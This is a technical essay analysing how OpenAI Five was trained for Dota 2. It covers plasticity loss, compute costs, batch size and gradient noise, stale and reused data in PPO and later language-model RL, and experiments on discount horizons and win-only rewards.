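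Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a controlled version of the comparison between OpenAI Five and Rerun. They trained PPO agents on small mazes in successive rounds, and compared agents that kept their parameters between rounds with agents that started each round from scratch. When each round replaced the old mazes with 100 new ones from the same distribution, the agents that kept their parameters did worse than those that started over.

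OpenAI's changes mostly added to Dota without removing anything, so they more closely resemble another of Juliani and Ash's tests, in which each round added 100 mazes to the existing ones. Earlier training helped somewhat on the training mazes, but agents that kept their parameters did worse on unfamiliar mazes than agents that started afresh. OpenAI Five may have shown a similar weakness against Rerun, whose play it had never encountered.

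PPO's clipping doesn't protect against such failures. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) describes PPO agents playing Atari games. Their networks gradually lost the ability to tell situations apart, the probability ratios then moved far outside the clipping range, and the agents could not recover. OpenAI Five never collapsed this way, so if it lost plasticity, the loss was much milder.

The diagnosis remains uncertain, partly because researchers disagree about what causes plasticity loss. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey covering about fifty remedies, concludes that nobody can predict which environments will trigger a severe loss. *AltNet* (2025) uses an agent's performance as a stand-in for its plasticity, because plasticity can't be measured directly without a known cause.

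In October 2026, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that there was still no consensus on the causes. They studied PPO policies that draw each action from a bell curve, and proved that as the curve narrows, the gradients grow and the training objective becomes more sharply curved, which makes stable updates harder. OpenAI Five chose its actions from lists of options, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

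Size is another reason for caution. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that an earlier study found severe plasticity loss in a language model with fewer than a million parameters. OpenAI Five had over 150 times as many. But larger systems may not be immune. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) reports that language models trained for too long on example answers improve less in later reinforcement learning, and attributes this to lost plasticity.

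OpenAI published no counts of inactive units or measurements of weight growth that would show whether OpenAI Five had these symptoms. Several other differences could also explain its lower level:

- OpenAI Five had gone through 220,000 versions and Rerun had reached 54,000 by day 42, so the length of training could have done the damage without any surgery.
- Rerun spent its whole run on the final version of the game, while OpenAI Five had only about two and a half weeks on version 7.21 before OpenAI switched it off.
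- Rerun had the full-sized LSTM from the start, whereas OpenAI Five's early experience shaped a network with half as many memory units.
- OpenAI Five's final learning rate was a fifth of Rerun's lowest, which may have slowed its adaptation to late changes.

Training Rerun, without surgery, for as many versions as OpenAI Five would have been a useful test. If Rerun had levelled off too, long training would be a more likely explanation than surgery. OpenAI stopped Rerun while it was still improving, so its eventual lead over OpenAI Five is also unknown.

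### Two anomalies

OpenAI Five may have benefited from gaining access to items gradually. Rerun could buy every item from the beginning, including Divine Rapier, a very valuable item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up. As Rerun's heroes began using Rapiers, their rewards and TrueSkill rating fell, in what Berner and colleagues call a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment with Rapiers banned, the rating kept rising.

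OpenAI Five had received the same item in November 2018 without any such decline. Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit made the difference. It was at 1 when OpenAI Five received the item, so the heroes shared all rewards equally and it mattered less which teammate held the Rapier. Rerun started at a team spirit of 0.3, so a hero's rewards could swing widely as the item changed hands, which may have kept the value function from learning to predict them. Sharing can't remove the swing when an enemy picks up the Rapier, but it spreads the loss over five heroes. OpenAI did not test this explanation by giving Rerun the item at a team spirit of 1.

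The decline also resembles a finding by Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*. They added noise to simulated control tasks and found that in the hardest settings, unstable value learning was a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity. The parallel is loose because their agents used a different algorithm, but the finding shows that an agent can stop improving for reasons other than plasticity loss. The decline also limits how far Rerun counts as a repeat, since the final code didn't work reliably with the final list of items.

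The other anomaly is that replacing the 128 leftover team-spirit parameters with zeros raised the agent's win rate to about 55%. The parameters were still in the network because OpenAI's surgery tools could not easily remove them.

These parameters fed into a layer that computes *Wg* + *B*, where *g* is the input and *B* is a learned constant. A part of *g* that never changes only adds a constant to the output, so adjusting *B* could have produced the same improvement. Training had not made that adjustment in all that time. The zeros hardly changed the shaped reward, so PPO had little gradient signal in that direction, and the missed improvement is not clear evidence of lost plasticity.

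### Compute and money

A petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. By the match against OG, OpenAI Five had used 770 ± 50 of them:

$$770\times8.64\times10^{19}\approx6.7\times10^{22}\ \text{operations}$$

Total training compute had reached 820 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI switched the agent off nine days later. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations. OpenAI estimated that its one-on-one bot used 8 petaflop/s-days and the five-player version of early August 2018 used 35.

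The totals for the two long runs cover only the optimiser GPUs, which accounted for roughly 30% of the money OpenAI spent on OpenAI Five. The forward-pass GPUs and the rollout CPUs accounted for another 30% each, and the remaining 10% went to everything else, such as evaluation and parameter storage.

The total also excludes much of OpenAI's discarded work, including small experiments, false starts and the runs before the last restart. OpenAI calculated it from a simplified history of the run, multiplying the number of gradient steps between major changes by the number of GPUs and the operations per step. The total seems to exclude reverted training too, since OpenAI counts only 180 days of training in a ten-month run. If so, the omission could be large.

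Leaving out failed attempts was normal practice, but surgery makes the reported total harder to interpret. Suppose a team trains an agent for five months and then changes the game. The total excludes those months if the team restarts and includes them if it performs surgery, although they used the same compute either way. Berner and colleagues advise taking OpenAI Five's figure "with a large grain of salt". Rerun's figure doesn't have this problem, but it omits the ten months of work that produced Rerun's code and settings.

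OpenAI has not published the cost in dollars, but emails from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contain an early estimate. Altman told Microsoft in 2017 that the five-player project would need "something like $300M" of computing at the list prices of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now* reports. OpenAI had paid well below list price under an earlier deal, getting $60 million worth of Azure computing for $10 million, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work*. The estimate also predates the five-player system, which OpenAI ended up training on Google's cloud.

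### Forty-five thousand years of play

OpenAI Five had played about 10,000 of its 45,000 years of Dota by The International. At 7.5 time steps per second, the larger figure comes to

$$45{,}000\times3.16\times10^{7}\times7.5\approx1.1\times10^{13}\ \text{time steps}$$

The training log supports this number. About seven million gradient steps, each on a batch of one to three million time steps, add up to between 0.7 × 10¹³ and 2.2 × 10¹³ time steps.

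In a 2018 interview, Greg Brockman compared the system's daily play with the practice of human professionals. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk* quotes an estimate that becoming a professional takes at least 12,000 hours, and PCGamesInsider.biz gives up to 20,000 hours from the same interview. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of play are about 394 million hours, or between 20,000 and 33,000 times those estimates. Counting each hero's experience separately multiplies the ratio by five.

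Humans and OpenAI Five each have advantages in this comparison. A human beginner already knows what a map, a weapon and a teammate are, and can learn from guides and coaches. OpenAI Five started with random parameters, but people had designed its reward function and scripted its item purchases. It also learned to play only 17 heroes, while a professional has to cope with more than 100.

Rerun needed much less play than the original run. Each version used 32 batches of 983,040 time steps, so the first 54,000 versions correspond to about 7,200 years of play. The total may have reached around 9,000 years by the time OpenAI stopped the run. That is still at least 3,000 times as much practice as a human professional needs.

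## Experiments on batch size, stale data and reused data

Berner and colleagues also ran small experiments, varying one factor at a time, to find out which parts of the system mattered. Three of the factors were how much data went into each update, how old the data was and how often the optimisers used it.

### How OpenAI ran the tests

All the runs used the five-against-five game and the full-sized network, with about an eighth of Rerun's machines. The baseline had 64 optimiser GPUs, 64 forward-pass GPUs and 6,400 rollout CPUs, and its batches held 122,880 time steps. Each run covered about a week of early training. OpenAI compared the runs at ratings up to 175, well above the scripted bot's 105 but far below the 254 of the agent that beat OG.

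The comparison rests on how soon each run reached a given TrueSkill rating *T*:

$$\text{speedup}(T)=\frac{\text{versions the baseline needs to reach }T}{\text{versions the variant needs to reach }T}$$

A variant that reaches a given skill level in half as many versions as the baseline has a speedup of 2. Each version takes 32 gradient steps, so speedup compares numbers of updates and does not account for the data or hardware used for each one.

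OpenAI trained the baseline four times with identical settings, and the ratings differed by about 2 points. It trained most variants only once and used the same 2-point spread to estimate their uncertainty. This is precise enough to detect a halving of training speed, but not a difference of a few per cent. OpenAI also kept the learning rate and the other settings fixed in every variant, although a larger batch may work best with a higher learning rate.

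### Eight times the data per update

With a batch of Rerun's size (983,040 time steps), the agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as with the baseline batch. The batch was eight times as large, so the agent needed 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 times as much play to reach that rating. OpenAI had hoped for a speedup close to eight.

Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun's two months of training would have taken five months with the smaller batch. The slower run would have needed only an eighth of the machines, so the larger batch saved time but used about three times as much computing in total. The speedup from larger batches was greater at a rating of 175 than at 100, however, so a run with small batches might have taken well over five months to become superhuman.

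The 2.5-fold speedup is uncertain because OpenAI used the same learning rate, 0.00005, for both batch sizes. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, recommend changing Adam's learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as long as the batch is fairly small. By that rule, a batch eight times as large needs a learning rate 2.8 times as high. The true speedup is below 2.5 if OpenAI's rate suited the large batch, because the small batch was then at a disadvantage, and above 2.5 if the rate suited the small batch.

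### The gradient noise scale

With a very small batch, the gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each update almost twice as useful. With a very large batch, any two random batches give nearly the same gradient, and doubling the size mostly wastes computing. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked with the Dota team to find where one situation gives way to the other. They use a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

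$$\mathcal B=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

*G* is the true gradient, averaged over all possible data, and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients from single examples. When the batch size equals $\mathcal B$, the noise in the batch's average gradient is as large as the true gradient.

In the earlier example of the hero and the nearly dead creep, the result of stepping forward varies by about 0.43 around an average advantage of 0.075. The corresponding ratio is (0.43 ÷ 0.075)², or about 33, so after 33 tries the typical error is as large as the advantage. If the hero masters this decision and moves on to a subtler one, with the same variation but an advantage of only 0.0075, the ratio rises to about 3,300. McCandlish and colleagues likewise expect the noise scale to grow during training, because an agent learns the large, obvious improvements first and the remaining ones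 are small compared with the noise. They also expect the noise scale to be higher in games with long delays between actions and rewards.

Their theory predicts how updates and data trade off against each other:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1$$

Here *S* is the number of updates needed to reach a given skill, and *E* is the number of examples. $S_{\min}$ is the fewest updates that could suffice, approached with very large batches, and $E_{\min}$ is the fewest examples, approached with very small ones. The ratio $E_{\min}/S_{\min}$ is the critical batch size, at which training takes $2S_{\min}$ updates and $2E_{\min}$ examples. The noise scale should roughly predict this batch size.

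Fitting this formula to the speedup of 2.5 gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 time steps at a rating of 175. The baseline batch was less than half that size and Rerun's was nearly four times as large, which would explain why the gain fell so far short of eight. A single ratio can't test the formula, but the measurements by McCandlish and colleagues suggest that the critical size rises a great deal later on:

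| | Noise scale, early | Noise scale, average | Critical batch, early | Critical batch, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota, one against one | 100,000 | 300,000 | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota, five against five | 100,000 | 24,000,000 | Not measured | Over 8,000,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI's batches never held more than about 3.1 million time steps, so the Dota figures are probably in game frames or single-hero observations. Each time step contains four game frames and five single-hero observations, so the average noise scale for the full game would then be 5 to 6 million time steps. If the critical size were that high, the formula predicts that going from the baseline batch size to Rerun's would make training about seven times faster.

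The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. McCandlish and colleagues did not measure the critical batch size for the full game because the runs would have taken too much compute. Instead, they took the batch size OpenAI was using at the time, 8 million, as a lower bound, but using a large batch doesn't show that it was efficient. In the one-against-one game, where they measured both quantities, the average noise scale was a tenth of the critical batch size, so the noise scale is only a rough guide. The sixtyfold rise in the critical batch size for that game is the best direct evidence that larger batches become useful as a Dota agent improves.

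This trade-off is not specific to PPO. McCandlish and colleagues also found it in image classification, language modelling and Atari agents that learned with a simpler policy-gradient method. Training on Dota could benefit from batches of a million time steps because its gradients are so noisy.

### How skill grows with network size and play

In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) looked for regular relationships between skill, network size and the amount of play. One of their tasks was one-against-one Dota, for which they used PPO to train LSTM networks with widths from 8 to 4,096 for between 13.6 billion and 82.6 billion interactions with the game.

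Scores in most games don't rise smoothly with training, so Hilton and colleagues measured an agent's skill by the least computing with which any network of the same type reached the same score. Calling this quantity *I*, they found that it approximately follows

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,b}}=\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{p}+\left(\frac{m}{E}\right)^{q}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of interactions, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each task. More play shrinks only the second term, so a small network eventually stops improving however long it trains. A large network with too little play is limited by the second term in the same way.

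The law also gives the best network size for a fixed amount of compute. For Dota, that size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.76, so with ten times the compute, the best network would be about 5.8 times as large and play about 1.7 times as much. Hilton and colleagues don't trust the exact exponent, partly because more careful measurements of language models lowered the equivalent figure from 0.73 to about 0.50. After August 2018, OpenAI Five's scaling fit neither 0.76 nor 0.50, because its network stayed at about 157 million parameters while its total play rose from 10,000 years to 45,000.

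TrueSkill in the one-against-one game followed a similar law, but the law did not fit well at higher ratings. Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks of this type may have a maximum rating that more computing would not raise. They also estimate that an infinitely wide LSTM would need 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a human to reach the same level. Larger networks would therefore have reduced the amount of play OpenAI's method needed, but it would still have needed far more than a human does.

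OpenAI had no scaling laws to plan with in 2018 and adjusted its main run by hand. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to small runs in two other games and used them to predict the results and best settings of runs with up to 100 times the compute. Both games were single-player, so it is unclear from the study whether such predictions would work in self-play, where the opponents change as the agent improves.

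### Stale data

In their Dota runs, Hilton, Tang and Schulman used only on-policy data and never reused it. OpenAI had learned this caution from experience. It had expected slightly old data to do little harm, because its large batches and low learning rate made the policy change slowly.

To test the effect of stale data, Berner and colleagues made the rollout machines hold finished pieces of play in a queue before sending them to the optimisers, with a longer queue producing staler data. Increasing staleness by about 8 versions, or 256 gradient steps, slowed learning markedly, even though those steps took only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. The final system aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0 seems to have gained little, since OpenAI's strictly on-policy run improved at about the same rate per version.

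The queue reproduces only the time data spends waiting for the optimiser. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), a study of language models, separates this delay from the staleness that builds up while a rollout is still in progress. The queue added waiting time to 34-second pieces of play. OpenAI's original system sent only whole games, so the opening of a game could be hours old when its last moves were fresh. The queue experiment doesn't show how harmful that mixture of old and fresh data was.

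### Reused data

Berner and colleagues defined sample reuse as the rate at which the optimisers draw samples divided by the rate at which new ones arrive. They raised it by cutting the number of rollout CPUs and forward-pass GPUs to a half, a quarter and an eighth while keeping the optimisers unchanged. In another run, they lowered it by doubling the rollout machines. The measured reuse ranged from 0.57 to 6.3.

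Using each sample two or three times roughly halved the speed of learning. When each sample was used 6.3 times on average, the agent seemed to level off below a rating of 75, which is worse than the scripted bot. The paper's main text gives this figure as 8, which is the factor by which the number of machines was cut, not the measured reuse.

A reuse of 2 halved the speed as measured in updates, but each update received half as much new data, so the agent reached the same rating after about the same amount of play. At a reuse of 3, it needed about a third less play. A second or third use of the data therefore had almost no benefit, but did no clear harm. If the cost shares of the main run applied here, a run with a reuse of 2 or 3 would still have cost 20–40% more than the baseline to reach the same skill.

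The run with doubled rollout machines did best after about 5,000 versions, even though it discarded much of its data. Berner and colleagues describe the improvement as small but significant. Because the optimisers draw samples at random, at an average reuse of 1 they should miss about 37% of samples, use 37% once and use 26% more than once. At an average reuse of 0.57, they should use only about 11% more than once. By the same cost shares, the extra machines would have raised the cost of each update by about 60%.

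As reuse rose, the data also became less varied and staler. Berner and colleagues point out the loss of variety, which occurs because fewer rollout machines play fewer games at the same time. In the most extreme run, 800 CPUs supplied optimisers that normally drew on 6,400. The data became staler because samples stayed in the experience buffer for longer. A buffer holds 4,096 samples, and at a reuse of 1 about 120 new ones arrive for every gradient step, so a sample stays for about 34 steps, or one version. At a reuse of 6.3 it stays for about 215 steps, or nearly seven versions. Some of the damage in that run may have come from old or repetitive data rather than from reuse itself. Changing the reuse while keeping the number of games and the age of the data constant would have separated these effects.

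Berner and colleagues conclude that data quality matters even more than the amount of compute. A run with an eighth of all Rerun's machines took 2.5 times as many updates to reach a rating of 175. When OpenAI then cut that smaller run's rollout machines to an eighth and left its other machines unchanged, the agent never became competent. The balance between collecting data and learning from it evidently mattered a great deal, at least early in training.

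### PPO's two uses for the old policy

In the Dota experiments, extra passes over each batch did little or nothing to reduce the amount of play needed for training. Yet the 2017 paper that introduced PPO presented these passes as the method's main advantage over the plain policy gradient, and clipping was meant to make them safe.

Using fresh data about once probably also meant that PPO rarely clipped ratios, but Berner and colleagues report no clipping rate to confirm this. Hilton and colleagues recommend checking that rate in their work on batch size. If PPO clips far fewer than 1% of ratios, they suggest collecting more data between updates of the old policy. If it clips far more than 10% in a single pass, the learning rate is often too high. They also recommend starting any new task with one pass over the data, because this is the easiest way to keep training stable.

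Their experiments help explain why PPO performs so badly on stale data. Ordinary PPO uses the same old policy both to correct for the fact that another policy chose the recorded action and to limit how fast the policy changes. The correction requires the policy that chose the action, but any recent policy can be used to limit the change.

Suppose a hero took a good action that the policy gave a probability of 0.10. By the time the data reaches the optimiser, the probability has risen to 0.15, and the next update would raise it to 0.16. The ratio of this new probability to the original one is 1.6, above PPO's limit of 1.2, so the sample has no effect even though the update is small. If PPO instead compares the new policy with the recent one, which gave the action a probability of 0.15, the ratio is about 1.07 and the sample counts. But PPO then treats the sample as if the recent policy had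 produced it, which distorts the gradient.

Hilton and colleagues separate the two jobs:

$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{recent}}}{\pi_{\text{behaviour}}}\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\right)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{recent}}}$$

In the example, the ratio inside the clip is 1.07, and the factor in front, 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, makes the correction. The idea was tested on 16 simple video games with deliberately delayed data. Even a small delay made both ordinary versions of PPO worse, but the separated version lost little until the data was about eight rounds old. With the default settings, a round was 24 gradient steps, close to the 32 in one of OpenAI's versions, although the learning rate was ten times OpenAI's.

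Part of OpenAI's trouble with stale data may therefore have come from PPO's objective. The Dota paper doesn't specify which old policy the ratio used, so it is unclear which of the two faults applied. Berner and colleagues suggested looking for methods that tolerate off-policy data better. The separated objective is one, but nobody has reported testing it on the full game of Dota.

The same change makes an algorithm much less sensitive to batch size. Ordinary PPO replaces the old policy more often when batches are smaller, which loosens the limit on how fast the policy can change. Hilton and colleagues kept that limit constant by using a moving average of recent policies, and adjusted the learning rate and a few other settings to match. Reducing the number of games running in parallel from 256 to 1 then required more updates, but with the same amount of play it changed the final normalised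 score by only 0.052. Most of that difference came from one of the games tested.

### The same limits in language-model training

Companies that train language models with policy-gradient methods also have to deal with stale data. The model writes many answers at once, some far longer than others, and waiting for the longest leaves hardware idle. Many systems therefore keep updating the model while it finishes its answers, so parts of those answers come from older versions of the model. Most of the studies below use GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value function. They usually measure staleness in updates or training steps, while OpenAI measured it in versions of 32 gradient steps, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

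Later work also found that stale and reused data can hurt learning. *GAC* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO lost a lot of accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed completely at 32. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm when the number of updates per set of answers rose from 4 to 16. *StaleFlow* (2026) describes the same tradeoff as OpenAI: older data generally makes learning worse but lets the hardware do more work.

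Training can be faster overall with much staler data than OpenAI accepted. *RLAX* (2025) describes a large training system whose main run allowed a staleness of up to 32. Compared with a limit of 16, this cut the average time per step from 75 seconds to 45 without reducing the improvement per step, so the model improved faster per hour. In other experiments, with a smaller model and few training examples, high staleness slowed learning. The developers recommend testing the limit separately for each workload.

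The limit depends partly on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of one to eight billion parameters, copying the latest version to the answer-writing system once every *S* updates. In the runs that mapped the limit, the highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/*S*, so doubling the delay meant roughly halving the learning rate. This makes sense because the harm comes from how far the policy has moved since it produced the data, which depends on the size of the updates as well as their number. A lower learning rate could also just postpone a collapse, so a long stretch of steady improvement didn't prove that a run was stable.

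The correction for old data matters as well. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems and refreshed the copy that wrote its answers every 96 updates. With PPO's clipped objective, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. Clipping had never taken effect, because the software computed each probability ratio against the learner's own current probabilities, and with one update per batch that ratio was always 1. Pan then weighted each word fragment by the ratio of the learner's probability of writing it to the old copy's, capped at 2. Accuracy ended at 76–79% with the same refresh interval.

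A queue bug in Pan's other training program turned a test of stale data into a test of reused data by making the model train on its first batch 33 times in a row. The corrected method then failed completely, but only after update 50, well after the repetition had ended. When every update used a new batch that was just as old, the method learned steadily. A rival method that ignores the old copy's probabilities did about equally well with or without the repetition. As in OpenAI's reuse experiment, the age of the data and the number of times the model trains on it are hard to tell apart unless researchers record both.

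Clipping can also be too strict for old data. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) finds that the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 removes only outliers when data is fairly fresh, which fits the idea that clipping seldom affected OpenAI Five. At a staleness of 1,024, the same range made learning level off early. Widening it to between 0 and 5 restored strong early progress, so even very old answers were still useful for training, but wide limits also let through destabilising updates. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the limit only for the stalest parts of the data and reports better results than with a fixed range.

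These studies make it unlikely that OpenAI's staleness limit of a few versions applies to policy-gradient methods in general, or even to the whole of its own run. OpenAI tested staleness with a learning rate of 0.00005, but the main run later used rates as low as 0.000001. If the relation Song and colleagues found also held in Dota, the agent could then have remained stable with data up to 50 times older. However, their relation describes when training collapses, while OpenAI measured how much stale data slows training. OpenAI also published no staleness test on a strong agent.

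## Experiments on planning horizon, reward design and exploration

The tests of batch size and data quality measured how efficiently PPO used its games. OpenAI also varied the task itself: how far ahead rewards counted, which results earned a reward, how heroes shared it, and how much randomness the games contained. These tests were again small runs covering early training, except for the test of planning horizon, which started from an agent that already played well.

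### Horizon and half-life

OpenAI described how far ahead an agent looks by its horizon:

$$H=\frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

Here *T* is the length of a time step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. A reward one horizon away counts for 37% of its value, and later rewards still count, but progressively less. The half-life, the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, is about 0.69 times the horizon.

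| Horizon | γ | Time steps | Half-life | Weight of a reward 20 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.99778 | 450 | 42 seconds | Almost 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.99926 | 1,350 | 2.1 minutes | 0.13% |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 2,700 | 4.2 minutes | 3.6% |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 6,300 | 9.7 minutes | 24% |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 27,000 | 42 minutes | 72% |

Horizon and half-life are easy to confuse. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the agent's "reward half-life" as 14 minutes, but this is almost certainly the 840-second horizon, which corresponds to a half-life of under ten minutes. That is still far longer than in earlier work. When OpenAI announced the system in June 2018, the longest half-life it could cite from another project was 46 seconds.

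A longer horizon also changes the agent's priorities by giving distant rewards more weight. For a hero at minute 20 of a game that its team will win at minute 40, killing a creep earns about 0.14, after the reduction that OpenAI applied to rewards as a game went on. The win is nominally worth 5, but with a horizon of 180 seconds it counts for only 0.006 from 20 minutes away, less than a twentieth of the reward for the creep. At 360 seconds the win counts for 0.18, slightly more than the creep, and at 840 seconds it counts for 1.2, more than eight times as much as the creep.

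### Longer horizons in a skilled agent

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued training copies of it with several horizons. They chose a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to do any long-term planning. One copy stayed at 180 seconds to show how much the extra training helped by itself. They then measured how often each copy beat the original agent. Longer horizons gave higher win rates up to the longest ones tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, but the gains shrank toward the top of the range.

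They conclude from this that PPO could assign credit accurately over 6 to 12 minutes. Irpan had expected the long horizon to require something besides PPO, and found PPO's success more surprising than the agent's handling of hidden information or a huge choice of actions.

Increasing the horizon from 360 to 840 seconds seems to have mattered little. Berner and colleagues list it among the changes that were "ultimately not important", because Rerun overtook OpenAI Five without it. This fits the experiment, in which the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

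It is less clear why the longer horizons helped. Extending the horizon past 180 seconds improved performance, so the agent did learn something from rewards more than three minutes away. It may have learned to plan ten minutes ahead. But a longer horizon also gives winning more weight relative to gold, which brings the shaped reward closer to what OpenAI actually wanted. That could help an agent even if its plans stayed quite short.

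In their study of scaling laws, Hilton and colleagues similarly suggest that the discount factor sets only an upper limit on how long-term a task is. The effective length depends on how long rewards take to follow the actions the agent is currently learning, and it may grow as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slower feedback.

### How credit travels back through minutes of play

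The advantage estimate in PPO covers a much shorter time than the horizon. With λ at 0.95, the weights that GAE gives to successive temporal-difference errors add up to about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 time steps, or 2.7 seconds of play. (Berner and colleagues print this as 1/λ = 20, but 1/0.95 is about 1.05.) Lengthening the horizon from 180 to 840 seconds raises the sum only from 19.7 to 19.9 time steps. Training also backpropagates through the network's memory over only 16 time steps at once, so credit for a tower that falls five minutes later has to come through the value function.

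Suppose a team gathers, marches across the map and destroys a tower. The value function first learns to predict reward soon when a tower is nearly destroyed. It can then learn to predict more reward a few seconds earlier, because that situation leads to one where the prediction is already high. With more training, the higher prediction spreads back to the march and then to the gathering.

A rough calculation suggests that this need not take long. If each version of the network carried the information back by 20 time steps, covering five minutes of play would take about 112 versions, which Rerun produced in around two hours. In practice the process is slower because each version corrects only a small part of the error. But the network also treats similar situations alike, so the information can skip many of the steps.

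Once the value function has learned that gathering near a tower is promising, an action can earn credit long before the tower falls. If a hero teleports to join the group, the predicted value rises within seconds, and GAE credits the teleport for that rise. To follow a long plan, the agent therefore needs to be able to recognise a good position. Dota makes this easier because most lasting gains, such as gold, items, levels and destroyed towers, remain visible in the network's input. A plan that depended on remembering an opponent's habit from ten minutes earlier would be much harder to learn.

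OpenAI's win predictor offers some evidence that information can travel this far. Berner and colleagues trained this extra output on the same 34-second segments of play as the rest of the network. Only the last segment of a game contains the result, so the training target for every other segment was the network's own prediction at the end of that segment. In a 38-minute game, information about the result therefore has to pass through about 67 segments to reach the opening. Berner and colleagues found the predictions reasonably accurate and well calibrated. When successive versions of Rerun assessed the first game against OG, their estimates gradually converged on those of OpenAI Five, which had played that game. However, predicting the winner is easier than choosing the right action, since even inexperienced spectators can often tell who is ahead.

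Longer horizons can also make learning noisier. Hilton and colleagues calculated that, in a simplified task where each time step is independent of the others, the variance of the gradient and the amount of data needed both grow roughly in proportion to the horizon once it is long. They tested this by having an agent label handwritten digits. Each label earned its reward at once, but the algorithm also credited that reward to earlier, unrelated labels. The data needed to reach 99% accuracy rose with the horizon almost as predicted.

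They had set λ to 1, so every reward within the horizon counted in full apart from discounting. OpenAI's value of 0.95 kept most of the noise from later rewards out of the advantage estimates, but made the estimates rely more on the value function. The lower λ may be why the agent could learn with a horizon of 6,300 time steps.

After the two defeats of August 2018, some observers thought the bots still lacked long-term planning. In the second game, the Chinese team gave most of its resources to one hero while the other four kept the opponents busy. According to *OpenAI's Dota 2 defeat is still a win for artificial intelligence*, the bots did not seem to notice. The AI researcher Andrey Kurenkov told the same outlet that such problems required new kinds of systems, but OpenAI disagreed. If the horizon was indeed the 14 minutes quoted at the time, it was already at its final setting. The agent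 that beat OG eight months later had a larger network and much more training, but it used the same algorithm and did not have a longer horizon.

### Training on wins and losses alone

Behavior that looks like long-term planning may need only a short horizon if the rewards arrive quickly. In June 2018, OpenAI said its agent gave up gold to attack towers as a team, and took this as a sign of long-term planning. But under the reward weights OpenAI later published, each hero received a reward of at least 2.25 for a tower, the same as for 375 gold, and two-thirds of it arrived while the tower was losing health. A hero could therefore prefer the tower by looking ahead only to the end of the attack, without accounting for how the tower would help win the game.

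One commenter raised the same objection in an online discussion that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had started about the announcement. The commenter suspected that the system worked mainly because of reward shaping, and that learning would be intractable without it. gwern replied that a test on the one-on-one version of the game suggested otherwise.

In that test, OpenAI rewarded the agent only for winning or losing. Training took about ten times as long and partly stalled in the middle, whereas OpenAI's learning curves were usually smooth. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, about the level of semi-professionals, compared with 90 for the best one-on-one bot. These ratings use a different scale from the five-player agents' ratings. The agent trained on 4,500 processor cores and 16 GPUs, a small fraction of what OpenAI was using for the full game.

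Berner and colleagues later repeated the test in the five-player game. To their surprise, the agent reached a rating of 155, well above the scripted bot's 105, though it needed far more training than an agent with shaped rewards. They gave it a horizon of one hour instead of the usual 180 seconds, so that a win 45 minutes away counted for about 47% of its value rather than less than a millionth.

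This agent seemed to play worse at the start of a game, but it had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect this if the value function learns backward from the result, since a late fight is only a few minutes from the win or loss, while information about the result reaches the opening last.

Self-play probably made this possible. An agent that played only against professionals would lose every game, so it would learn nothing from a reward for winning. Against an equal opponent, even a beginner both wins and loses about half the time. In the discussion that gwern started, a commenter relayed a point from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. As the commenter understood it, gradient noise increases exponentially with the difficulty of exploration, but self-play and shaped rewards had kept it under control.

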